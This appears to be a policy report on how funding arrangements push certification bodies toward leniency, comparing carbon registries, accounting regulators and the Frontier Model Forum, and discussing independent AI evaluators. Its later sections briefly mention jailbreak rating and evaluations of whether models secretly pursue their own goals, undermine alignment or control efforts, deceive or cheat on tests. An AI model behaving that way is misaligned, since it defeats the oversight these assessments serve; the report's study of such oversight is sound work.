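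FSC's annual fees brought in $69.9m in 2024, up from $62.0m in 2023. Higher prices explain most of the increase. FSC raised its rates by 8.7% for inflation at the start of the year, according to the certification body BM TRADA's *Annual Administration Fee (AAF) Update*. That would add $5.4m to the 2023 total, or about 69% of the rise. The remaining $2.4m must have come from other changes, such as new certificates or companies moving into higher fee classes.

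FSC therefore earned more without certifying many more companies, and there is no sign that the higher price drove many away. This suggests FSC could recover some of the cost of a stricter rule by charging more.

FSC's increased spending has left it less room to absorb a loss of fees. Its surplus before interest and tax fell from $15.4m in 2023 to $6.6m in 2024, as it spent $6.6m more on consultants and $5.1m more on staff. It could have lost a fifth of its fees in 2023 and still covered its operating costs, but losing a tenth in 2024 would have put it in deficit.

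### How much Verra's reputation cost it

Verra's revenue fell by $8.1m in 2022, before the Guardian's investigation, and by only another $4.7m over the next two years, so the investigation does not explain most of the loss. Earlier criticism may have put some buyers off, but weaker demand for other reasons probably explains part of the 2022 fall.

Verra also lost much less than the market, with its revenue falling by 8% while the value of voluntary carbon transactions fell from $1.9bn in 2022 to $723m in 2023. Verra collects its levy when developers request credits, so a fall in the price of credits does not reduce it directly. The higher levy helped too. If Verra had kept its usual rate of 14 cents, its levies would have fallen from $27.7m to about $17m, instead of $23m, assuming developers requested the same number of credits, spread evenly through the year.

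So exposure probably cost Verra income, but the loss came late and Verra passed some of it on to developers. A standard-setter that can do this has less to fear from a scandal, which weakens the argument that concern for its reputation will keep it strict.

The difficulty of forecasting deforestation explains some of the over-crediting. Nobody could know in 2011 how much forest around Kariba would disappear, so the forecast could have been wrong even if nobody was lenient. That uncertainty is still a poor excuse for waiting ten years to compare the forecast with what happened. Verra had the money to check sooner during the boom, but its income from levies gave it a reason to wait.

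When its income fell, Verra adopted a stricter forest methodology, rejected the rice projects and raised its prices. A body that cared only about issuing more credits would be expected to loosen its rules instead. Concern for its reputation explains Verra's behaviour better than the volume incentive does, though the Integrity Council's reviews and the threat of losing buyers also pushed it to act this way.

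FSC has not had to make a comparable choice for reasons of forestry alone. It could face one if the birch investigation finds widespread fraud. Withdrawing 5,000 average certificates would cost FSC about $5.4m a year, most of its 2024 operating surplus.

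## Ways to collect money from companies without rewarding leniency

FSC loses fees when it withdraws certificates, and Verra loses levies when it tightens a methodology. In a Transparency International U.S. report, Ostfeld recommends that carbon standard-setters instead rely on income that does not depend on how many credits they issue. The group's director, Gary Kalman, adds in ImpactAlpha's *Addressing conflicts of interest in the voluntary carbon market* that a standard-setter keeps almost all of the levy on each extra credit as gain, because issuing it costs little or nothing, whereas a clothing maker has to buy cloth for every extra shirt.

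The registries told Carbon Pulse in 2023 that nobody except the companies they charge would pay for their work. That is a serious objection to relying on donors, but a standard-setter can keep charging the same companies and change what it charges them for.

### Charging for the review

A standard-setter can charge developers a flat fee to review each claim. The developer pays when it applies and gets no refund if the claim fails, and the fee is the same for claims of any size. The standard-setter therefore loses no income when a stricter rule shrinks claims, though it still loses the fee when a developer goes elsewhere.

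Carbon registries already charge fixed fees for reviews in addition to their charges per credit. ACR charges $2,000 to review a project's listing and $20,000 for the first review of a new methodology, and it charges the methodology fee again if the review takes more than two rounds. But on a claim of 1,000,000 tonnes, Verra's fee for reviewing the verification is only about 1% of what it collects from its per-credit levy.

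A standard-setter funded only by review fees would have to charge far more for each review. If it needed $25m a year and carried out 1,000 reviews, each would have to cost $25,000. A project with 1,000,000 credits would then pay about a ninth of Verra's present levy. A project with 10,000 credits would pay $25,000 instead of $2,300, and at $5 a credit the new fee would take half of its sales. Gold Standard takes 40% off its review fees for very small projects, but even with that discount the small project would pay 30% of its sales.

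The fee could instead rise with the hectares of forest or the number of villages an auditor has to visit. Large projects would then pay more, but the standard-setter would gain nothing from a generous estimate of the tonnes they saved.

### Charging later in a credit's life

Owners pay ACR's 30-cent activation fee only when they want to transfer or retire a credit. ACR therefore earns nothing from credits that nobody wants to use, and it loses fees if buyers stop trusting a type of project before its owners activate their credits.

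ACR's fee still depends on volume, as Carbon Pulse pointed out when the fee was 15 cents. ACR has since doubled it. If a stricter rule cuts a project from 1,000,000 credits to 600,000 and the developer would have activated them all, ACR loses $120,000, compared with $92,000 for Verra. Because ACR charges later, it also loses the money when its own reviewers make the cut, whereas Verra keeps its full levy, so ACR's reviewers have a worse incentive than Verra's on this point.

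Verra also collects some money after it issues credits. Its 2025 fee changes added a two-cent charge each time a credit changes hands, which usually happens four or five times, according to S&P Global. Together with the two cents due at retirement, these charges come to 10 to 12 cents per credit, about half the issuance levy. A reviewer who cuts 400,000 credits from a claim could therefore cost Verra $40,000 to $48,000 in later fees.

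### Charging the buyer

The registry Isometric is funded by fees from the companies that buy credits. Each fee is based on the size of the buyer's order and does not change if the project earns fewer credits than expected. Isometric's *Aligning incentives* describes the fee as a kind of insurance. Buyers often pay for credits only on delivery, so if a project fails, the buyer loses the fee but avoids paying much more for worthless credits.

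Isometric gains nothing by over-crediting a project that buyers have already ordered from, but it does gain from larger orders. It is also a commercial company whose backers include the owner of the New York Stock Exchange. A respondent to a public consultation, summarised in Isometric (2023), warned that a developer might inflate its forecast so that the flat fee looks like 5% of the cost of the credits instead of 15%. Isometric replied that its price reflects the work of verifying each type of project, which does not remove the developer's motive to inflate the forecast.

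This model also works only if buyers want accurate results. Investors who pay for bond ratings sometimes prefer generous ones, and a company looking for a cheap climate claim might also prefer a generous assessment.

Isometric's fees are high, at between $2 and $30 a tonne, depending on the type of project and how many credits the supplier earned the year before. Even the lowest rates, $2 or $3, are 40% to 60% of the value of a credit that sells for $5. The comparison with Verra is a little unfair, because Isometric's fee includes the auditors, whom Verra's developers pay separately. May (2025), in *Pricing at Isometric*, accepts that some orders cost more than they would elsewhere, and names Microsoft, Google, Boeing and Stripe among the buyers Isometric has worked with.

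These companies' payments show that the registries were wrong to say no other payer exists. But the companies buy credits for removing carbon from the air, and Isometric does not cover forest protection. Nobody has shown that buyers of $5 forest credits would pay this way.

### A compulsory levy

American accounting uses a mandatory levy on companies. Before 2002, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the country's accounting rules, relied on voluntary contributions from companies and accounting firms and on sales of its publications. The accounting profession largely supervised its own auditors. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a separate regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and gave both bodies the right to a yearly levy.

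Each body sets a budget, and its levy cannot exceed the expenses the law allows it to recover. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator, must approve the PCAOB's budget and levy, and it reviews FASB's levy. Listed companies pay the levies according to their market value, and stockbrokers pay part of the PCAOB's. In 2024, 8,706 companies paid FASB's levy, according to CFO Dive, at an average of about $4,900 each.

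Because the budget is set first, a strict rule does not reduce the total collected. A company that dislikes the rule still has to pay unless it gives up its stock market listing. However, the levy covers only part of FASB's costs, and both levies fell in 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB budget | about $400m | $362.1m |
| PCAOB levy | $375.9m | $306m |
| FASB budget | just over $56m | $55.3m |
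| FASB levy | $32.8m | about $29m |

The PCAOB has since adopted a smaller budget of $350m for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

### Who controls the levy

Critics of compulsory funding object that an industry can still capture a body funded this way through the politicians and officials who oversee it. The SEC has many chances to influence the PCAOB. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) says the SEC gave the PCAOB guidance before the 2026 budget took shape, held meetings about the draft, and responded formally before the board voted. SEC chair Paul Atkins called this oversight "a crucial check" on the PCAOB's power over audit firms and compared the levy to a tax, as quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026).

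The PCAOB expected to shrink from 864 staff to 817 during 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that the cuts could lead it to inspect fewer audits. The PCAOB then proposed dropping some quality-control rules it had adopted in 2024, including one requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

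The levy did not protect the PCAOB's old rules, and although companies could not refuse to pay it, their bills still shrank once the government's priorities changed. None of this proves that audit firms captured the PCAOB, whose new leaders may sincerely think the old rules cost more than they were worth.

Influence can also affect which topics standard-setters write rules about. Francine McKenna, who teaches at Montclair State University, told CFO Dive that FASB projects with support, such as cryptocurrency, move very fast, while others never reach the agenda or take 14 years.

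A levy for carbon standards would cost each payer little. If the companies that paid for FASB in 2024 had split Verra's fee income for that year equally, each would have paid about $3,060. Deciding who should pay and which standard-setters should receive the money would be harder. Many listed companies never buy a carbon credit. A law could charge only those that do, but it would have to set the standard-setter's budget first, as Sarbanes-Oxley does. Otherwise, the standard-setter would again earn more when companies used more credits.

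### The forest project under each charge

The table uses the forest project and the $25,000 review fee from above. The project can claim 1,000,000 tonnes under a generous methodology and 600,000 under a stricter one, and the table assumes the developer activates every credit.

| Charge | Generous rule | Stricter rule | Claim rejected at review | Developer leaves for a looser competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
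| Verra's levy | $230,000 | $138,000 | $0 | $0 |
| ACR's activation fee | $300,000 | $180,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Flat review fee | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 |
| Compulsory levy | Budget unchanged | Budget unchanged | Budget unchanged | Budget unchanged |
| Developer's sales at $5 | $5m | $3m | $0 | $5m |

With a flat fee, the standard-setter can adopt the stricter rule or reject the claim without losing revenue. Even if this developer left, the standard-setter would lose only $25,000 instead of $230,000. Departures across the whole market are still a serious threat, because a rule that drove away 40% of projects would cut review fees by 40%, a loss that only the compulsory levy prevents.

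Changing the standard-setter's charges does not change the developer's own interest. The developer still gains $2m from the generous rule, and as long as it chooses its auditor, it can look for one that will help.

### Taking the choice of auditor away from the client

A standard-setter or regulator can collect audit fees in a common fund, choose each project's auditor and pay the auditor from the fund. The auditor then has no reason to fear losing the client over an honest report. The trial in Gujarat did this, assigning auditors at random, and combined it with repeat measurements and better pay. Isometric also chooses and pays its auditors. Ostfeld proposes selecting auditors at random from a qualified pool, having a second auditor review the first one's work, and rewarding auditors who find problems.

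In *Building on Strengths, Addressing Challenges*, its reply to reform proposals from the rating company Renoster, Verra rejects assigning auditors at random. Accreditation rules require auditors to check that they have the time and staff before they accept a job, and if the chosen firm declined, Verra would have to start again. A firm without local staff might also cost twice as much as one nearby. Elsewhere, Verra argues that projects differ too much for standard prices, so auditors and developers have to negotiate.

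These are good objections to a blind draw from every approved auditor. Verra could answer most of them by drawing only from firms that say they have staff available for that region and type of project, and by having those firms quote their prices to the fund. But Verra had only 33 approved auditors at the end of 2024, so the pool for some projects might contain only two or three. If those firms are all lenient, choosing among them at random achieves little.

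A common fund also gives auditors a reason to please whoever runs it. If Verra ran it while still charging per tonne claimed, auditors would depend on an organisation that earns more from larger claims. Somebody with no stake in the number of tonnes claimed would have to run the fund, or at least the draw. Even then, an honest auditor would have to pass a project that met a weak methodology.

The carbon market has moved slowly on this. A working group of auditors, developers, carbon programmes and other experts met between September 2025 and February 2026. According to ICVCM's *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026), the group recommended clearer rules on auditors' fees, forbidden relationships and repeat work for the same client. Some members thought it could help if carbon programmes contracted with auditors in other ways, but the group made no recommendation on this. That may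 be partly because it included auditors and developers who benefit from the present system.

### Separate legal bodies

If one organisation writes the rules and another certifies companies, the rule-writers don't have to negotiate fees with those companies. But much of the conflict of interest remains if the two organisations share an owner or a budget.

Suppose a certifier earns $20m a year, spends $15m on its own work and passes $5m to a separate company that writes the rules. If a stricter rule drives away 40% of the certifier's clients, its income falls to $12m. Unless it cuts its own costs, it has nothing left for the rule-writers, who lose their budget even though they have their own offices and board. A shared owner can create the same incentive to be lenient without that payment, because it appoints the managers of both companies and bears the loss. The Science Based Targets initiative,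 which owns the company that checks targets, has this problem.

American accounting separates the work more fully. FASB writes the accounting rules, private firms audit companies' accounts, and the PCAOB inspects the auditors. FASB and the PCAOB are funded by separate levies, so neither pays for the other. But both answer to the SEC, and a change in SEC policy can affect both at once.

Separation means paying for duplicate managers and offices, and rule-writers may hear less about how their rules fail in practice. It also does little to prevent leniency if both organisations rely on the same payer. In the carbon credit market, which Battocletti et al. (2024) describe as a "double-gatekeeper market", a project needs approval from both an auditor and a standard-setter to receive credits, and the developer pays both.

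### Checks from outside

A standard-setter would have a direct financial reason to be careful if it had to replace the excess credits it issued. In the forest example, Verra earns $92,000 from the extra 400,000 credits, and replacing them at $5 each would cost $2m. The generous rule would lose Verra money on average if the chance of having to replace them were above about 5%. At present, Verra asks the developer to compensate for excess credits.

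Full liability could bankrupt a standard-setter after one large failure, and fear of bankruptcy might make it less willing to admit mistakes. Insurance could spread the cost, and an insurer would have its own reason to inspect projects. Verra has considered insurance but thinks it is probably unworkable for now because suitable policies do not exist.

Outsiders could earn rewards for finding errors. Elias Ayrey of Renoster suggested to Carbon Pulse that the market copy Google, which pays hackers who report flaws in its software. A reward of 10% of the value of the excess credits would be $200,000 in the forest example, enough to pay for a good deal of satellite analysis. These claims would be harder to judge than reports of software flaws, which an engineer can test, because experts can argue for years over how much forest a project saved. An independent panel would have to decide, and its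 funding could not be left to the standard-setter's discretion.

Buyers already pay rating companies to examine credits before they buy. Sylvera warned about Kariba two years before Verra's review, so these ratings can find errors early. But they protect only the buyers who consult them, and Verra can keep issuing credits that a rating company considers worthless.

A government could run the test instead. Laurie Wayburn, president of the Pacific Forest Trust, suggested a scheme like Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances, in which each methodology would have to pass before developers could earn credits under it. California's own forest rules also led to over-crediting, which is a reason for caution.

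All these checks depend on data. According to Ostfeld, the four main carbon standard-setters do not require developers to publish everything outsiders need to check their calculations, and the public rarely learns of failed audits. Much of what is public is in PDF files that are hard to analyse in bulk. California passed a law in 2023 requiring sellers of offsets to disclose more, with the first disclosures due by January 2025. Isometric publishes its audit results and the data behind its credits. Publishing data costs little compared with the other remedies, though developers may object to revealing commercial information. The data are also useful only if somebody has the money to study them.

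### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Pressure it removes | Pressure it leaves | Who uses it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat review fee | Lost income when claims shrink | Lost income when clients leave | ACR and Verra, for a small part of their income | High fees for small projects |
| Activation fee | Reward for issuing credits nobody uses | Lost income when fewer credits enter use | ACR | Later, less certain income |
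| Buyer-paid fee | Dependence on the developer | Wish for larger orders | Isometric | $2 to $30 a tonne |
| Assigned auditors and a common fund | Auditor's fear of losing the client | Weak rules, and the interests of whoever runs the fund | Isometric, the Gujarat trial | Higher audit fees, possible delays |
| Separate legal bodies | Fee negotiations by rule-writers | Any shared owner, budget or payer | FASB and the PCAOB | Duplicate staff |
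| Compulsory levy | Threat to stop paying | Political control of the budget | FASB and the PCAOB | A new law, and a charge on unwilling companies |
| Liability for excess credits | Standard-setter's gain from over-crediting | Reluctance to admit mistakes | None of the large carbon registries | Risk of bankruptcy |

For a single project, changing who chooses the auditor would do more to reduce leniency than changing the fee base, because the developer has far more at stake than Verra does. The fee base matters more when Verra revises a methodology for the whole market.

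Verra could introduce a flat review fee on its own. Assigning auditors on its own would be riskier, because developers who wanted to keep choosing their auditors could move to another registry. The Integrity Council could reduce that risk by requiring every programme that wants its label to assign auditors.

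## The Frontier Model Forum and the funding of AI safety assessment

The Frontier Model Forum does not certify AI companies, so it cannot press them to change by withholding a label, as the Integrity Council does with carbon programmes. Its *Publications* page lists its output up to July 2026: 18 issue briefs, five technical reports, one research update, five comments to the US government and testimony to a congressional subcommittee. Any leniency that its funding causes should therefore appear in what the Forum asks, in these documents, of the companies that pay for them.

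### Who pays for the Forum and who runs it

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is a 501(c)(6) organization, the American tax category for business associations, and says it does not lobby. Its tax filing for the year to June 2024, reproduced by Siviq, shows $2m in membership dues and no donations. The Forum spent $1.03m that year and kept the rest. Its *Annual Report* for 2024–25 puts operating revenue at $2m in the 2024 financial year and $3m in 2025, about a tenth of Verra's.

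These figures fit a flat fee of $500,000 per company, paid by four members in the first year and six in the second. At the end of June 2024, the Forum had yet to receive exactly $500,000, which could be one company's fee.

Each voting member appoints one director. The annual report lists Nicole Foster of Amazon, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina of Meta, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Sasha Baker of OpenAI. Four of the six have "policy" or "global affairs" in their job titles. The 2024 filing counts four of the five voting directors at the time as independent. The fifth is presumably the executive director, Chris Meserole, whom the Forum pays. On this form, as in Verra's case, "independent" does not indicate who a director's main employer is.

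Most of the members were still active in late 2026. When the Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards), executives from five member companies praised it in the Forum's announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Nobody from Meta did, but that does not show that Meta has left or disagrees.

### How members could weaken a document

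If the fees are equal, losing one member would cost the Forum a sixth of its income, a far larger share than Verra or FSC would lose if any one client left. But the sum is small for companies of this size, and the other five could replace it by paying $100,000 more each. Losing the member would harm the Forum more than losing the fee, because the Forum could no longer claim to describe what the leading developers do.

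The threat to leave may also have been weaker at first. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria required companies to commit to at least three years of financial support. If the founders accepted the same terms in July 2023, they have been free to leave since July 2026, and Amazon and Meta will be free to leave from May 2027.

If the staff look for wording that all six companies will accept, a member can influence a document without threatening anything. Members can also shape a document when the Forum reviews public comments. Anyone may comment on the new method for scoring jailbreaks until 21 December 2026, but the Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members". The method scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A shared score makes it harder for a company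 to play down a serious flaw, but the announcement sets no deadline for fixing one.

The Forum presents its closeness to the companies as a strength because it draws on their technical expertise. This is reasonable for some of its work. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Companies would probably be less willing to share these details with an outside critic.

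The nuclear industry's institute became strict partly because an accident at one company would hurt the whole industry. AI companies may also fear that one company's accident would bring regulation for all of them. But unlike the institute, the Forum has no inspectors, and a company that leaves it does not risk losing its insurance.

### Its report on risk thresholds

Each of the six members has written its own frontier AI framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities would make the company add safeguards or stop. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys these policies without setting a common threshold. Under these policies, a company typically first tests whether a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. If it does, the company decides whether its safeguards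 reduce the risk enough for release.

The second step depends on what the company compares the risk with. It can use a fixed baseline, such as the risk in 2023, or count only the risk its model adds beyond the risk from existing tools. The Forum warns that the second method allows "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one.

Suppose a company may release any model that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by less than 0.5 percentage points over the chance just before its release. If ten models in a row each add 0.4 points, all ten pass, and the chance rises by 4 points in total. If the increase were measured from a fixed baseline, the second model would fail because the total would reach 0.8 points.

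The table gives the members' positions as the Forum described them in June 2025. Some have probably changed since.

| Company | What it compares risk with, or when it may relax safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline before safeguards. It may reconsider the safeguards it requires if a rival reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, but must stay more cautious than that rival |
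| OpenAI | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. It must confirm that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google | Its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Microsoft | The help a model gives beyond available tools, including open-weight models |
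| Meta | Outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, could not already produce |
| Amazon | Material help beyond public research or existing tools |

The Forum calls the choice of baseline an open question. It puts forward only one approach, in which companies keep standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to check. That is weaker than the exceptions at Anthropic and OpenAI, which require the company to stay ahead of the rival that prompted the change. Under the Forum's approach, companies could all lower their standards together and still match one another.

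Critics of member-funded bodies would expect this, but an honest survey of six different policies might produce the same result. An association that only wanted to protect its members could also have left out the warning about risk creep. The Forum went further on biology in a May 2025 brief, where it described an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold, although a model that reaches that threshold only "may" need more assessment or safeguards.

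### Its report on outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) covers three uses of outside assessors: checking a company's own tests, running different tests, and providing expertise the company lacks. It gives detailed technical advice. For instance, it advises assessors to ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology, and to check whether companies are treating the absence of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

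The report imposes few obligations. It recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" and describes its contents as current practice, since no prescribed standards existed. It sets no schedule and no duty to publish results. A company's own staff can do some of the independent testing if they are sufficiently separate from the teams they check. The report says assessors should exercise independent judgement, but does not discuss whether they may own shares in the company or depend on its fees.

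Other rules and recommendations are more demanding in several respects. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is voluntary but helps companies show that they comply with EU law. California passed a law on frontier AI that September. *Frontier AI auditing* is an independent proposal for audits that would give outsiders a graded level of confidence in a company's safety claims.

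| Subject | The Forum | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of the riskiest models | Where appropriate | The EU code requires it, with exceptions for models similar to safe ones and for companies that cannot find a qualified assessor | Forum weaker |
| Disclosure of outside testing | No duty | California requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Forum weaker |
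| Assessors' access | The minimum information necessary | *Frontier AI auditing* calls for deep access to non-public information and continuous monitoring | Forum weaker |
| Main risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour | California covers broadly the same risks, and the EU code adds harmful manipulation | Equal to California, narrower than the EU |
| Support for outside evaluation | Companies had to show evidence of it to join, under the 2024 criteria | California does not oblige developers to use outside evaluators | Forum stricter |

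Existing members decide who joins, so the last row depends on how they judge applicants. That row concerns admission, and the criteria do not specify what happens to a company that stops supporting outside evaluation after joining.

The laws and the Forum's membership rules also cover different models. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), EU law uses a cut-off of 10^25 calculations in training, and California and New York use 10^26. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A very capable model trained with little computing power could therefore meet the Forum's definition but fall outside the laws. If an older model was trained with a lot of computing power, the laws could still cover it even though it no longer meets the Forum's definition.

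Five of the Forum's six members signed the EU code in the summer of 2025, and Meta refused. The Forum's report on outside assessment, published that August, contains no requirement as firm as the one those five had just accepted. That fits the suspicion that an association asks only for what its most reluctant member will accept. But Meta's refusal may have had no effect on the report, since it expressly excludes assessments for regulatory compliance and the Forum had probably been drafting it for months.

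The Forum can also defend its caution on technical grounds. Few organisations could do rigorous assessments in 2025, and a fixed standard might have locked in poor tests. This is a good reason not to prescribe a particular biology test, but a weaker reason not to recommend that assessors publish their conclusions, because publication does not depend on the quality of any one test.

No study appears to have tested whether the Forum's funding or board has weakened its advice. To find out, researchers would need earlier drafts and the members' comments on them. With only the final documents, they cannot tell whether a company removed a stricter recommendation or nobody proposed one.

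### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also manages money from outside its membership. In October 2023 its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors created the AI Safety Fund, which the annual report describes as a $12m initiative. The donors were Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

The companies did not run the fund at first. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described it as "administered independently" by Meridian Prime. The Meridian Institute, which managed the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over.

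The first round of grants gave $4m to 12 recipients. In late 2025 the Frontier Model Forum awarded more than $5.2m to another 11, chosen from over 100 proposals. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly pursue goals of their own, and SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people cause biological disasters. A year later, Apollo was assessing OpenAI's models and SecureBio was working as an evaluator for Anthropic.

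AI companies helped pay two of their assessors through a fund that their own association managed. This is less worrying than a company paying directly for a verdict, because the grants supported research projects, philanthropists supplied part of the money, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could cancel a grant alone. The Gujarat trial also paid auditors from a central fund, but the polluting factories did not run that fund.

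The closure of Meridian removed a useful safeguard, because an assessor hoping for another grant now has to apply to an organisation whose directors work for the companies the assessor evaluates. The effect may be small, since most of the money was spent in the two rounds and the Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow research projects. If the companies refill the fund, having an outside body choose the recipients again would be a cheap improvement.

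### Who pays the assessors

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, asks the public for donations. It has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. A company that dislikes a METR report therefore has no payment to withhold, but it can make the next evaluation harder by withdrawing access or credits.

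Other assessors have more commercial interests. Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and the non-profit Transluce offers Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave. AI developers are natural customers for such tools, so an assessor might hesitate to offend them. Goodfire, one of the assessors OpenAI chose in November 2026, received investment in 2025 from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. That gives Goodfire little reason to favour OpenAI, but it could raise doubts about a harsh verdict on OpenAI.

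Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is a member of the Forum, and this test of independence is more specific than anything on the subject in the Forum's 2025 report.

The test is harder to apply to Accenture, the consultancy that Anthropic also uses as an evaluator. Accenture is far too large to depend on one client's evaluation fees. But it may hope to work with Anthropic on other business, and research on auditors in other industries links this kind of hope to leniency.

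An assessor can also depend on a company for access. METR and Apollo can study a released model from outside, but only the company can let them see its training runs, internal tests and unreleased models. If only two companies gave an assessor this access and one withdrew it over a harsh report, the assessor would lose half of its most valuable work, even if its income did not change. Rules about fees and shareholdings do not remove this pressure to be lenient.

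### What assessors can see and publish

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions, but it cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

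The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended heavily on it.

METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

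Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing methods that speed up research could accelerate the race that the assessment is meant to monitor. But readers must trust METR's judgement on the most important points, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. A second assessor or a government office with access to the full version could check METR's reading without exposing the secrets to competitors.

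OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms also provide for dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods.

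| Arrangement | Staff and time | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Risk assessment, including how far AI speeds up research | No veto, but Anthropic can redact. METR can disclose whether redactions affected its findings |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them | Public reports. Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
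| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Findings for the company and the public |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its investigation as essential. This right makes it harder for OpenAI to obstruct the investigation unnoticed. If OpenAI refused to show Apollo a training run, Apollo could tell readers that the investigation had a gap. Without that right, readers might take a narrow investigation that found nothing as evidence that nothing was wrong.

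Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the narrower task of reviewing tests that OpenAI has already designed. The pilot's six weeks may be enough to find a bad test, but they leave little time to see whether OpenAI fixes it.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside researchers employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

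Both companies have given assessors more access than the minimum the Forum recommended in 2025, and Anthropic has given much more. This suggests that the Forum's advice does not prevent a member from being stricter, and it also shows that both programmes are voluntary. Even if a company pays its assessors nothing, it keeps much of a paying client's power when it chooses them, decides what they see and can end the arrangement.

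### A planned authority for AI standards

The leading companies are also planning a body that would do more than publish advice. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the US government might soon agree on a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms. That plan stalled after a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration.

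OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies hope to launch it, as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 and without government oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. It would be both a standard-setter and an accreditor, as those terms are used in forest and fishery certification.

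The comparison with FINRA leaves out two differences. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA, and American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it. A company could leave the planned AI authority at any time. If the three founders shared the costs equally, one departure would remove a third of the budget, twice the share that the Forum would lose.

The authority's power over auditors could also create a problem, because an auditor that wanted to keep its accreditation would have to satisfy a body founded by the companies it audits. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, reports that the planners had considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser but had not yet approached everyone on their list. Barnes knows the subject well, but if she became an adviser while running METR, she would have to stay out of decisions about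 accrediting it.

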